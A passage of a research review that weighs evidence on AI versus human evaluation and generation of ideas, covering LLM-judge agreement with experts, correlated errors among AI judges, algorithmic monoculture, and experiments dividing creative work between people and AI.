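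## Whether AI or people should do the evaluating

The argument's fifth premise is that AI evaluates reliably. If the kitchen goods company collects a hundred varied ideas and its AI judge always picks a lunchbox, the company gains nothing from the variety.

"Reliably" can mean several things. Researchers usually test whether a judge's scores match experts' scores, because experts can score a batch of ideas in an afternoon. The company cares more about whether the judge predicts which ideas will succeed, but finding out can take years. It also matters whether a judge makes the same mistakes as other judges, since a company may want a second opinion and many companies may use the same AI. These standards can conflict. For example, a judge that copied all of one expert's opinions would agree with that expert perfectly but would be useless as a second opinion.

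### Agreement with experts

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 models propose hypotheses based on questions from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They asked each preprint's authors to rate five of the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

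Three models rated hypotheses on the same nine-point scale: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any of the three qualities. The models rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ones low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

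Bunched scores can still be useful if they put ideas in the right order. A company that wants the ten best of a hundred ideas can take the ten highest scores, even if all hundred lie between 6 and 7. But the models mostly failed to order hypotheses correctly. When Bao and colleagues compared pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist, the models' novelty scores matched the scientist's ordering about as often as a coin toss would. When asked to compare two hypotheses directly, the models agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question.

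The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than those in the scientists' own papers (7.30 versus 6.20 for DeepSeek R1, and 6.67 versus 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). A judge with this tendency would be a poor choice for the proposed division, because it would discard human ideas whenever the pool included AI ideas. However, the scientists rated only AI hypotheses, so the study can't rule out that the AI hypotheses really were more novel.

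*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result with newer models. Three experts scored 72 proposals for AI research on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

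### Stronger models or an easier test

Part of the difference between 0.35 and 0.59 comes from the choice of model. Liu and colleagues had five models judge the same 72 proposals and kept the experts the same. The weakest model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43, which is 0.16 below the best.

How well models evaluate ideas also depends on the task. For *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 ideas from 293 people for solving two workplace problems and for saving water. Three trained people and six fairly small models rated the ideas for creativity. The models' correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a lighter version of one of the models that never exceeded 0.35 on the scientific hypotheses. It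 probably did better here because the ideas were easier to judge. An outsider can understand a plan for saving water but may not know, as a biology paper's author might, of a failed experiment that rules out a hypothesis.

The way researchers collect expert ratings can also raise or lower the correlation. In Bao and colleagues' study, scientists judged extensions of their own work and rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more probable. A judge who had never met the scientist could hardly reproduce that tendency. Some scientists may also have been stricter than others, which would lower the correlation even if a model ordered each scientist's hypotheses correctly. Differences in strictness can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did badly on pairs rated by the same person.

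Averaging several experts raises the correlation, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If experts correlate with one another at 0.57, one expert would correlate at about 0.67 with the average of three others. GPT-6 Astra's 0.59 therefore matches human performance if it measures agreement with individual experts, but falls a little short if it measures agreement with their average.

Liu and colleagues' sample is also small. With 72 proposals, a correlation of 0.59 on a single quality has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.72, though averaging over six qualities narrows this somewhat. GPT-6 Astra wrote all 72 proposals, so the test can't show whether the model would favor its own ideas over a person's. The result is good evidence that a strong model can rank AI proposals roughly as experts do, but it doesn't address Bao and colleagues' more worrying finding.

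Training on the right examples can also improve a model's judgment. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on the scientists' ratings. On new pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist found more novel 69% of the time, while the untrained judges had been near chance. Bao and colleagues point out that conference reviewers agree with one another on only 61% of pairs. But those reviewers came from different backgrounds and judged whole papers, while the trained model predicted one scientist's choice between two hypotheses, so the percentages don't show that the model judges better than people.

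Stronger models probably account for a good part of the gap, but these studies differ in too many ways to say exactly how much. Having GPT-6 Astra rate Bao and colleagues' hypotheses, including the human ones, would be a much better test.

### Whose standards to follow

Agreement with experts is a clear goal only if the experts agree about what makes an idea good. Lyu and colleagues took 26 standards that people use to judge creativity, from novelty and usefulness to a product's brand and how fashionable it is, and asked the six models how important each one was. On average, the models treated 17 as important, including all those related to novelty, but gave little weight to four of the five that concern an idea's social or commercial context.

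In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues showed people and models 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, with or without this kind of context. The context significantly changed people's ratings of the products' creativity but hardly changed the models' ratings.

Ignoring a famous brand name could be a strength or a weakness in a judge, depending on what the company wants to know. The name doesn't make a food container more inventive, so a judge that ignores it may assess the idea better. But the name may affect how many people buy the container, so the same judge may be worse at predicting sales.

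The models also differed in how many standards they treated as important. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast each had 20, compared with 12 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models with more standards agreed better with the human raters, though with only six models this could be a coincidence. Still, the differences between models mean that a company's choice of AI judge can affect which ideas it keeps.

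Business experts disagree even more than the experts who assessed the research proposals. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), experts with at least five years' experience in their fields scored 307 AI-generated product ideas based on patents. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than that. For ideas about language technology, alpha was 0.48 for market size, −0.03 for technical validity and −0.23 for whether customers needed the product.

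The experts agreed more on which ideas belonged in the top half. Hirota and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of ideas that two experts both put in their top halves by the number that at least one of them did. It reached 0.71 in one case, but two people each picking half the ideas at random would average about 0.33, so part of any overlap is luck.

Hirota and colleagues then tried to imitate the experts with four Qwen3 models. When the models had only the written scoring guide, their agreement with the experts was near zero for many of the qualities. Showing a model examples of other experts' scores usually improved agreement, and showing it scores from the expert it was imitating improved it more. Each expert was therefore fairly consistent, but they applied different standards.

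A company that trains its AI judge on the average of its experts' scores may lose ideas that one expert loves and the others dislike. It could instead set up a separate judge for each expert and keep each judge's favorites. This would preserve more variety, although Hirota and colleagues did not test whether it leads to better products.

Even one expert's standards may change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 57 researchers repeatedly rate the same control idea alongside AI-generated ideas, in two waves. They dispute the common assumption that scientists' evaluations are an unchanging gold standard. An AI judge trained on last year's ratings may need retraining even if it imitated them well.

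### Screening ideas for real organizations

Organizations that run idea contests can receive thousands of entries, so they have a practical reason to use AI judges. *Can AI Help in Ideation?* used 4,191 ideas from 21 contests and found that a simple statistical model was good at screening out ideas that experts considered bad. But even the best of the earlier theory-based models could not match experts at choosing the best ideas. Removing bad ideas saves reading time, but a company that will build only one or two products still needs someone who can recognize the best ideas.

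Yang, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, studied a platform whose experts had rated 74,436 ideas in 153 contests for major advertisers. They combined a language model with a machine-learning model trained on past expert ratings and on the ideas that clients finally chose. The combination could have reduced evaluation effort by 28.4%, but they attribute only 3.8% of that reduction, or about 1% of the original effort, to the language model. The rest came from giving more weight to the expert scores that best matched what clients wanted.

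The language model looks more useful when judged by how many experts the platform could have done without. Machine learning alone would have made three of every ten unnecessary, and adding the language model raised this to five. The easiest experts to replace were not necessarily the worst. These results come closer to predicting success than agreement with experts does, because they use the clients' final choices, but an advertisement that a client chose may still fail to sell anything.

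Many organizations will keep a person in charge and let AI advise. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, shows how much such advice can influence the person. In a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs contests for social entrepreneurs, 72 experts and 156 other people screened 48 entries to a health equity contest. Some entries came with no advice, some with GPT-4's recommendation, and some with its recommendation and reasons. The table shows the share of entries that screeners passed.

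| GPT-4's recommendation | No advice shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Screeners working alone would have passed about three-quarters of the entries that GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds. Seeing GPT-4's recommendation changed many of their decisions, and seeing its reasons changed more. The reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, perhaps because screeners could check those criteria themselves. GPT-4 influenced experts as much as everyone else.

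GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 entries, but Lane and colleagues had set the pass mark so that more than half would fail. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Bao and colleagues' finding that AI rarely rejects an idea. Organizations can make an AI judge as strict as they like by raising the pass mark, but this doesn't improve its ranking of the ideas.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that screeners made better decisions with AI advice than without it. When the AI also gave reasons, screeners followed its advice more often, but their decisions were no better than with the advice alone. There was also some evidence that the reasons led them to reject unconventional entries with high potential more often. The proposed division is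 meant to protect these entries, so a company that wants an independent human opinion should probably collect it before showing anyone the AI's reasons.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Asking several AI judges seems like an easy way to get independent opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how independent such opinions are. Their judges compared pairs of chatbot answers for which the better answer was already known, so the researchers could see when judges made the same error. They calculated how many fully independent judges would provide as much statistical information:

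effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation between errors)

Ten judges, made from five small open models with two kinds of prompt, had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Although they came from different companies, three much stronger models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

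The three stronger models were still better judges. They were right 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% for the five small models when they compared the answers directly. Taking the stronger models' majority view raised accuracy only to 93.3%. On a second set of answers, about safety, their majority view was right just 68.0% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a mixed panel of six strong and five weak models. Independent opinions can therefore be worth having even from weaker judges, at least when the strong ones are often wrong.

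Hossain and colleagues did not test judgments of ideas, but other studies have found similar patterns. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the average rating from all six models correlated with human ratings at 0.50, slightly below the best single model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

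Such mistakes also matter when one AI generates and another evaluates. Kim and colleagues used some models to judge the answers of others, and the judges gave weaker models too much credit. When a judge shared a model's wrong answer, it marked that answer as correct. If two AI systems both assume that customers care about tracking freshness, the second won't catch the first one's mistake.

### Why one good judge can lower total quality

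An evaluator that every firm uses can do harm even if it is better than each firm's own evaluator. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for a model in which two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining applicant.

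In a simplified example, two kitchenware companies each buy one idea from the same inventors' contest, where one idea is excellent and the many others are ordinary. Each company's own judge has a 60% chance of ranking the excellent idea first, and the two judges' mistakes are independent. An AI judge shared by both companies has an 80% chance. Any judge that misses the excellent idea ranks it too low for a company using that judge to buy it. If both companies want the excellent idea, each has an equal chance of getting it.

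The table shows a company's chance of getting the excellent idea.

| The company uses | Rival uses its own judge | Rival uses the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judge | 42% | 36% |
| The AI judge | 56% | 40% |

For example, if a company and its rival each use their own judge, the company's judge finds the idea 60% of the time. The rival's judge also finds it in 60% of those cases, and the company then loses it half the time. The company's chance of getting the idea is therefore 0.6 × (1 − 0.3), or 42%.

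Whatever its rival does, a company is better off using the AI judge. But when both use it, each company's chance of getting the excellent idea is 40%, compared with 42% when both use their own judges. With separate judges, at least one company finds the idea 84% of the time, because it is lost only if both judges miss it. With the shared judge, a single mistake loses the idea, so the figure falls to 80%. The pair does best, at 92%, when one company uses the AI and the other uses its own judge, but neither would want to be the one without the AI.

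The loss disappears if the AI is accurate enough; at 90% accuracy, a shared judge would beat the two separate ones. In this example, both companies choose the AI and end up worse off only if its accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples also show modest losses, such as a 4% fall in the total quality of the people hired. Under some assumptions about how judges make mistakes, sharing one does no harm.

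Raghavan has since argued that the danger is limited. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that human judges share biases too, such as favoring attractive job applicants. If the two companies' own judges always missed the same ideas, the companies would find the excellent one only 60% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan also simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. A single shared judge did worst, separate judges did better, and a shared judge that averaged all the separate opinions did best.

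That last result is a good argument for pooling opinions, but the opinions have to be independent. A panel of AI judges offers fewer independent opinions than its size suggests, and people who have read the same AI's reasons may not add many more. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a shared judge may also favor known quantities over more uncertain candidates. If it does, nobody finds out whether the unusual candidates would have been good.

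Companies may also adapt. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve greatly when firms respond strategically to a shared algorithm instead of following its ranking. A kitchenware company might choose the second-ranked idea if it expects every rival to want the first. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. The theory supports keeping some independent judges more than avoiding AI judges.

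### Letting AI generate and checking the results

The opposite division has AI produce the ideas while people or software check them. This works very well when checking is easy and reliable, as it was in mathematics in 2026. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI therefore posted nothing for more than nine in ten of the problems, but those failures didn't matter much because it could discard them.

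About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). Checking still found problems after publication. OpenAI withdrew three preprints because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026).

Some results are easy to check even without special software. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a certain quantity computed from a function built from polynomials is a nonzero constant, another polynomial function can undo it. In 2026, the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. A mathematician can check it by confirming that the quantity is a nonzero constant and that two different inputs give the same output, so no function can undo it. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian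 conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

A proof checker can verify a proof but not whether the theorem was worth proving, and most fields have no comparable tool. Research proposals in computer science are one example, because properly testing them takes a lot of work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked researchers to review ideas without telling them whether the ideas came from experts or from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel.

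*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested how such ideas worked out in practice. In the study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either an AI or a person. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. With only 43 projects, that reversal could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is less likely to be.

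This result makes agreement with experts a weaker standard for AI judges. A judge that had matched the first set of reviewers perfectly would also have overrated the AI ideas. Liu and colleagues' 0.59 measures agreement with experts who had read proposals that nobody in the study carried out.

How well the opposite division works, with AI proposing ideas and people choosing among them, also depends on what the AI leaves out. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as varied as those of the human authors, a more favorable result than most of the evidence on AI variety. However, all the models rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and in 90.6% of those cases none of the models did. Someone who only chooses among the AI's suggestions would miss those hypotheses.

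Giving people the final choice doesn't guarantee that unusual ideas survive, because human selectors can reduce variety too. In Bao and colleagues' study, when scientists said which hypotheses they would pursue, the probability that a hypothesis was true counted for more than twice as much as its novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI-generated hypotheses, regardless of how highly they rated them.

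*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did worse most clearly on tasks that involved making a decision. On tasks that involved creating something, they did better on average, but there were too few such experiments to be sure of the gain.

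People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are worse judges than the AI often overrule it when it is right. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. Their results are compatible with those of Lane and colleagues, who compared AI-assisted screeners with people working alone, not with the AI working alone. The experiments suggest that a company should find out who judges better before it asks a person to review every AI decision.

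The cost of checking also affects who should generate the ideas. Suppose the kitchen goods company has $10,000 to spend on checks that reveal an idea's true quality. It can get one idea from each of its hundred employees, or as many as it likes from an AI. The table uses the invented numbers from the earlier best-of-many example, in which AI-assisted ideas are better on average but more alike. It uses the numbers for AI-assisted ideas for the AI's own ideas too.

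| Cost of one check | Number of checks | Best employee idea | Best AI idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 100,000 | 2.51 (only 100 ideas) | 2.72 |
| $100 | 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| $5,000 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

When checking ideas takes almost no time or money, as in mathematics, the AI does better because it produces more of them. When the company can check only two ideas, it needs ideas that are good on average, and variety hardly helps. The employees' varied ideas are most valuable in between, when the company can check a hundred ideas but not a hundred thousand.

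If checking an idea properly means building a $5,000 prototype, the company could first have an AI judge or an expert pick the most promising of the hundred ideas. As in the earlier example, the employees' ideas then give the better pick only if the judge's scores correlate with true quality at more than about 0.4. The models in Bao and colleagues' study, at 0.35 or less, would fall below that threshold, and GPT-6 Astra, at 0.59, would exceed it. But both figures measure agreement with experts, so the company would still have to test its judge against products it has sold.

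## Where in the work a person should contribute

The kitchen goods company could involve its employees before the AI starts, after it finishes, or in between. Several experiments compare such arrangements directly, so they test the proposed division as a whole instead of one premise at a time.

### One human role in a chain of AI writers

Li and colleagues passed short stories along a chain of six stages: plan, write, review, revise, review again and revise again. A different contributor handled each stage, saw the previous contributor's work, and tried to make the story as creative as possible. In some chains every contributor was a person, and in others all were GPT-4 Turbo. In the remaining four conditions, people took one role (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) and the AI did the rest.

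The researchers aimed for about 24 chains per condition, spread over four writing prompts. They recruited 333 people. After removing 40 stories that showed signs of outside help or built on stories that did, they kept 427, counting each draft and revision separately. Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written them.

All-AI chains averaged 5.10 for creativity and 0.19 for diversity, while all-human chains averaged 4.35 and 0.53. The table shows how diversity changed when people took a single role.

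| Human role | Times a person contributed | AI stages after the last human contribution | Final diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Writing | 1 | 4 | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Revising | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |

(One sentence of the paper's results prints "Human Review" next to the figure of 0.401, which belongs to revising.)

Human planning comes closest to the proposed division. It closed about half the gap in diversity between all-AI and all-human chains. Human revising closed slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Revisers also contributed twice per chain and planners only once, so the extra human work might explain the difference.

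The all-AI chains were a weak baseline for diversity. The model ran at a temperature of 0.5 with the same random seed every time, which probably made its stories more alike. Li and colleagues tried a temperature of 1 with new seeds, and separately gave each AI contributor a different persona. Each change raised diversity, though not to the level of the all-human chains. Stories with a human plan also fell between the original all-AI chains and the all-human ones, so the experiment doesn't establish that a human planner adds more variety than better settings or prompts would.

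### Why a plan outlasts a draft

Stories that the AI drafted from human plans started out about as diverse as stories that people drafted from AI plans. By the final revision, the stories with human plans were more diverse by 0.08. They had also gone through one more AI stage than the others, so the amount of AI work can't explain why they kept more of their diversity.

A better explanation is that AI revision mostly changes the wording. Li and colleagues had another model, Grok 4.6, label every change in the all-human and all-AI chains. Paraphrases made up 44% of the AI's operations, and added detail made up another 10%. In one story, the AI changed "rendering her unseen" to "shielding her from the eyes", which describes the time traveler's invisibility in different words. People were more likely than the AI to remove something (14% of their operations) or give it a new role in the story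 (8%). One person turned a scene of a young man sleeping on a bench into an AI's first experience of consciousness, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

A plan sets a story's characters and events, which the AI tends to keep. If a person plans a story about a lighthouse keeper who is afraid of ships, five AI stages may replace every sentence but will probably leave the keeper and the fear. Someone who writes from an AI plan starts with a more familiar plot and has to add variety through scenes and phrasing, and later AI stages can remove that variety. This account fits the results, but the researchers did not test it directly because they labeled changes only in chains that did not mix people and AI.

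*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) shows the extent of the rewording by comparing human and AI revisions of essays. Its measure is zero when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and rises as their vocabularies diverge. People's revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku's averaged 0.476, even though it had expert feedback on what to fix. AI revision may therefore lose a writer's voice even when it keeps the plot.

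Product ideas also keep most of their variety when AI rewords them. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* compared students' product ideas with GPT-4's, then had a language model rephrase all of them. Between 80% and 90% of the difference in diversity between the two sets remained. A company that wants varied products therefore risks little by using AI only to tidy up the descriptions. The risk is greater for a magazine that wants varied prose.

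Human reviewers added almost no diversity because they could only give advice. The AI reviser used little of it, and the stories were no more diverse than all-AI stories at any stage. A reviewer who asks for a stranger ending still depends on the model to produce one. Reviewers might have more influence over a model that followed feedback more closely, and GPT-4 Turbo's behavior is weak evidence of how current models would respond.

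### How much diversity has to matter

The best role for a person depends on what the organization wants. Li and colleagues combined the two goals in a weighted score:

score = *u* × diversity + (1 − *u*) × creativity

Here *u* is the weight on diversity, from 0 to 1. The researchers expressed both measures in standard deviations. Reviewing scored highest when *u* was below 0.199, planning when it was between 0.199 and 0.502, and revising when it was above 0.502. Writing the draft never scored highest.

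These thresholds are less exact than they look, because none of the differences in average creativity among the four mixed conditions was statistically significant. Reviewing had the highest average, at 5.33, and revising the lowest, at 4.54. If the roles don't really differ in creativity, revising is best whenever diversity has any weight.

The published averages and thresholds also imply that stories with human plans averaged about 4.97 for creativity and that, at equal weights, a difference of 0.1 in diversity counts as much as one point of creativity. That equivalence reflects how much the scores varied in this experiment, and a publisher might value a point of creativity far more or far less.

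The 95% confidence interval for the creativity of human-revised stories runs from 4.09 to 4.97. At 4.97, revising would equal planning on creativity and beat it on diversity, so planning would never be the better choice. At 4.09, planning would be better until the weight on diversity reached 0.67. The threshold, estimated at 0.50, could therefore be almost anywhere from 0 to 0.67, even if every other figure were exact.

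The evidence that human revision reduces creativity is therefore weak. It also comes from amateurs who had about 15 minutes each, and other amateurs judged their work. A professional editor might add as much variety without lowering the ratings.

People enjoyed reviewing less than writing, but felt they contributed a similar amount creatively in every role. Adding enjoyment to the weighted score made little difference unless it was given nearly all the weight, in which case writing scored highest.

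### Assistants that ask instead of rewriting

A person can also stay in charge throughout while the assistant's behavior changes. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people for a new use for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. Some worked without AI, and some could chat freely with GPT-4.1. The others first wrote down an idea of their own and then used one of three versions of the same model:

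- The rewriting version turned the person's short idea into a finished one, which the person could edit.
- The suggesting version offered three alternatives and later three ways to develop the idea.
- The questioning version supplied facts about the technology and analogies from other fields, helped the person settle on one of three alternatives, and then asked questions about it.

Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated each idea's originality and usefulness, which together made up its quality score. Participants rated how much the idea felt like their own (1 to 7) and how much mental effort it took (0 to 100).

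| Kind of help | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Having the AI rewrite people's ideas and having people answer questions both improved quality significantly compared with no help. People who answered questions produced more diverse ideas and felt more ownership than those whose ideas the AI rewrote, but they also had to work harder.

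The researchers read 20 conversations for each kind of help. In 90% of the rewriting conversations, the person accepted the assistant's version. When the assistant asked questions instead, people added more of their own ideas. One person proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the assistant mentioned that the cameras could see in low light and infrared, the person developed the idea into a way to detect threats.

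The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because people in the rewriting group could use at most ten words for their first idea. In a second experiment, Maier and colleagues asked 640 people to suggest a product that British students would buy for less than £40, and limited everyone to 15 words. They also added a version that rewrote ideas step by step and let people choose among suggestions along the way.

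Questions again improved quality about as much as one-step rewriting did (0.49 and 0.50 standard deviations) and again led to more diverse ideas. But this time step-by-step rewriting produced ideas about as diverse as the questions did, and free chat produced more diverse ones. Suggestions, which had done little for diversity with the car parts, now produced much more diverse ideas than either kind of rewriting.

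In both experiments, one-step rewriting made ideas more alike than questions did. Free chat preserved diversity both times but didn't improve quality, and some of that diversity may have come from people ignoring the task's constraints. Questions were the only kind of help that combined better ideas with a strong sense of ownership in both experiments.

This arrangement reverses the roles in the story experiment's human-review condition, where a person commented and the AI decided what to change, so the comments had little effect. Here the AI asks and the person decides, and the answers come from a different person each time.

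### Naming problems for AI to solve

Employees might not need to think of products if they can say what annoys them. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* tested this with ideas for products that college students could buy for $50 or less. The researchers gave GPT-4o 100 ideas that MBA students had written in 2021. For each idea, they had the model propose ten different products that solved the same problem, then picked one at random.

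They compared the diversity of these 100 solutions with that of other sets of 100 ideas:

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o, with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving the students' problems | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, making ideas "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per conversation | 0.452 |

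Starting from the students' problems closed about two-thirds of the gap between the ideas from a plain request and the students' own ideas. But random personas, such as a nursing student who works nights, and design constraints, such as a product that must fold flat to fit in an envelope, did at least as well. Adding random Shakespeare sonnets to the request hardly helped (0.686), so the added variety seems to need to relate to the task.

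The last row may be the most relevant baseline for the kitchen goods company. With the plain request, GPT-4o wrote many ideas in one conversation and could avoid repeating itself. A hundred employees using separate conversations are closer to the one-idea condition, which had by far the lowest diversity. The company might gain variety just by asking for all hundred ideas at once.

Repeated improvement by AI, by contrast, reduced variety. After the model made each idea bolder twice, many of the products had similar features, especially scents. Under the proposed division, instructions such as "make it bolder" could therefore remove some of the variety that people had supplied.

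The study doesn't show whether human problems lead to better products than random personas do, because this comparison measured only diversity. The model also inferred each problem from a complete product idea that a student had written before such tools were common, so no student stated a problem to the AI directly. An employee who describes a real annoyance might give the model a problem it wouldn't have generated, or might only name an obvious one, such as lost lids.

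Another part of the study gives the company a reason to let AI work on the solutions. The researchers asked college-age Americans how likely they would be to buy each of 200 student ideas and 200 GPT-4 ideas. The average likelihood was 40% for the students' ideas and 46% to 49% for GPT-4's, depending on the prompt. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. Rewriting the students' ideas in GPT-4's style didn't raise their scores significantly, so more persuasive writing can't explain the gap.

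The students' ideas were slightly more novel, but the further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy it. Moon and colleagues' results were more encouraging for essays, advice and uses for objects, where unusual human ideas did well but weren't judged on whether people would buy them. For consumer products, people's unusual ideas may be more valuable as starting points than as finished proposals, although this study didn't test the quality of ideas developed that way.

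### AI help before and after the choice

An experiment found more benefit from bringing AI in earlier than the proposed division does, which is only after people have had their ideas. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, gave 148 teams of three Chinese students 40 minutes to design products that combined two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar. Teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best, and 10 minutes checking the result. Some teams could use DeepSeek V3.2 only while collecting ideas, and others only while choosing.

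Experts gave an average creativity rating of 4.88 to teams that had AI while collecting ideas, 4.52 to teams that had it while choosing among them, and 4.39 to teams without it. The difference between early and late help was statistically significant, but the difference between late help and none was not. Teams that had AI throughout did about as well as those that had it only at the start.

Early AI help left teams with about 20 different ideas to choose from, compared with about 4 for teams without AI, and they cut these to fewer than three proposals. If the ideas were independent and teams could always recognize the best, keeping the top three of 20 would give an average quality 1.47 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.34 for the top three of four.

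Teams that got the AI late often used it to look for more ideas when they should have been choosing. They used 29% of their requests at that stage to look for new ideas, compared with 11% for teams that had AI throughout. They also submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no clear gain in quality. Huang and colleagues argue that late ideas get into the final set because the team has too little time left to compare them with the others.

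This is evidence against excluding AI from idea generation when a team has few ideas of its own. It doesn't show that the early AI help was good for variety across teams. The number of ideas team members wrote themselves fell from 3.9 to 1.3, and nearly all the others came from the same model at a temperature of 0.1, so repetition between teams is likely.

The late teams also differ from the proposed division because they arrived with only about four ideas, so the AI had little to help them choose from. A company that has already collected a hundred ideas from its employees doesn't have that problem. It should still ask the AI to compare and develop those ideas, and it should judge any new suggestion against them.

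### Effort after AI has done the creative part

People may also contribute less when they believe a machine has already done the interesting work. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) tested this with representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Everyone rated the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Half were told a marketing professional had written them, and half that AI marketing software had. At the end, participants could offer a slogan of their own.

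About 26% volunteered. People who thought the slogans came from AI were 3.4 percentage points less likely to do so, a drop of about 13% relative to the average, and found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations.

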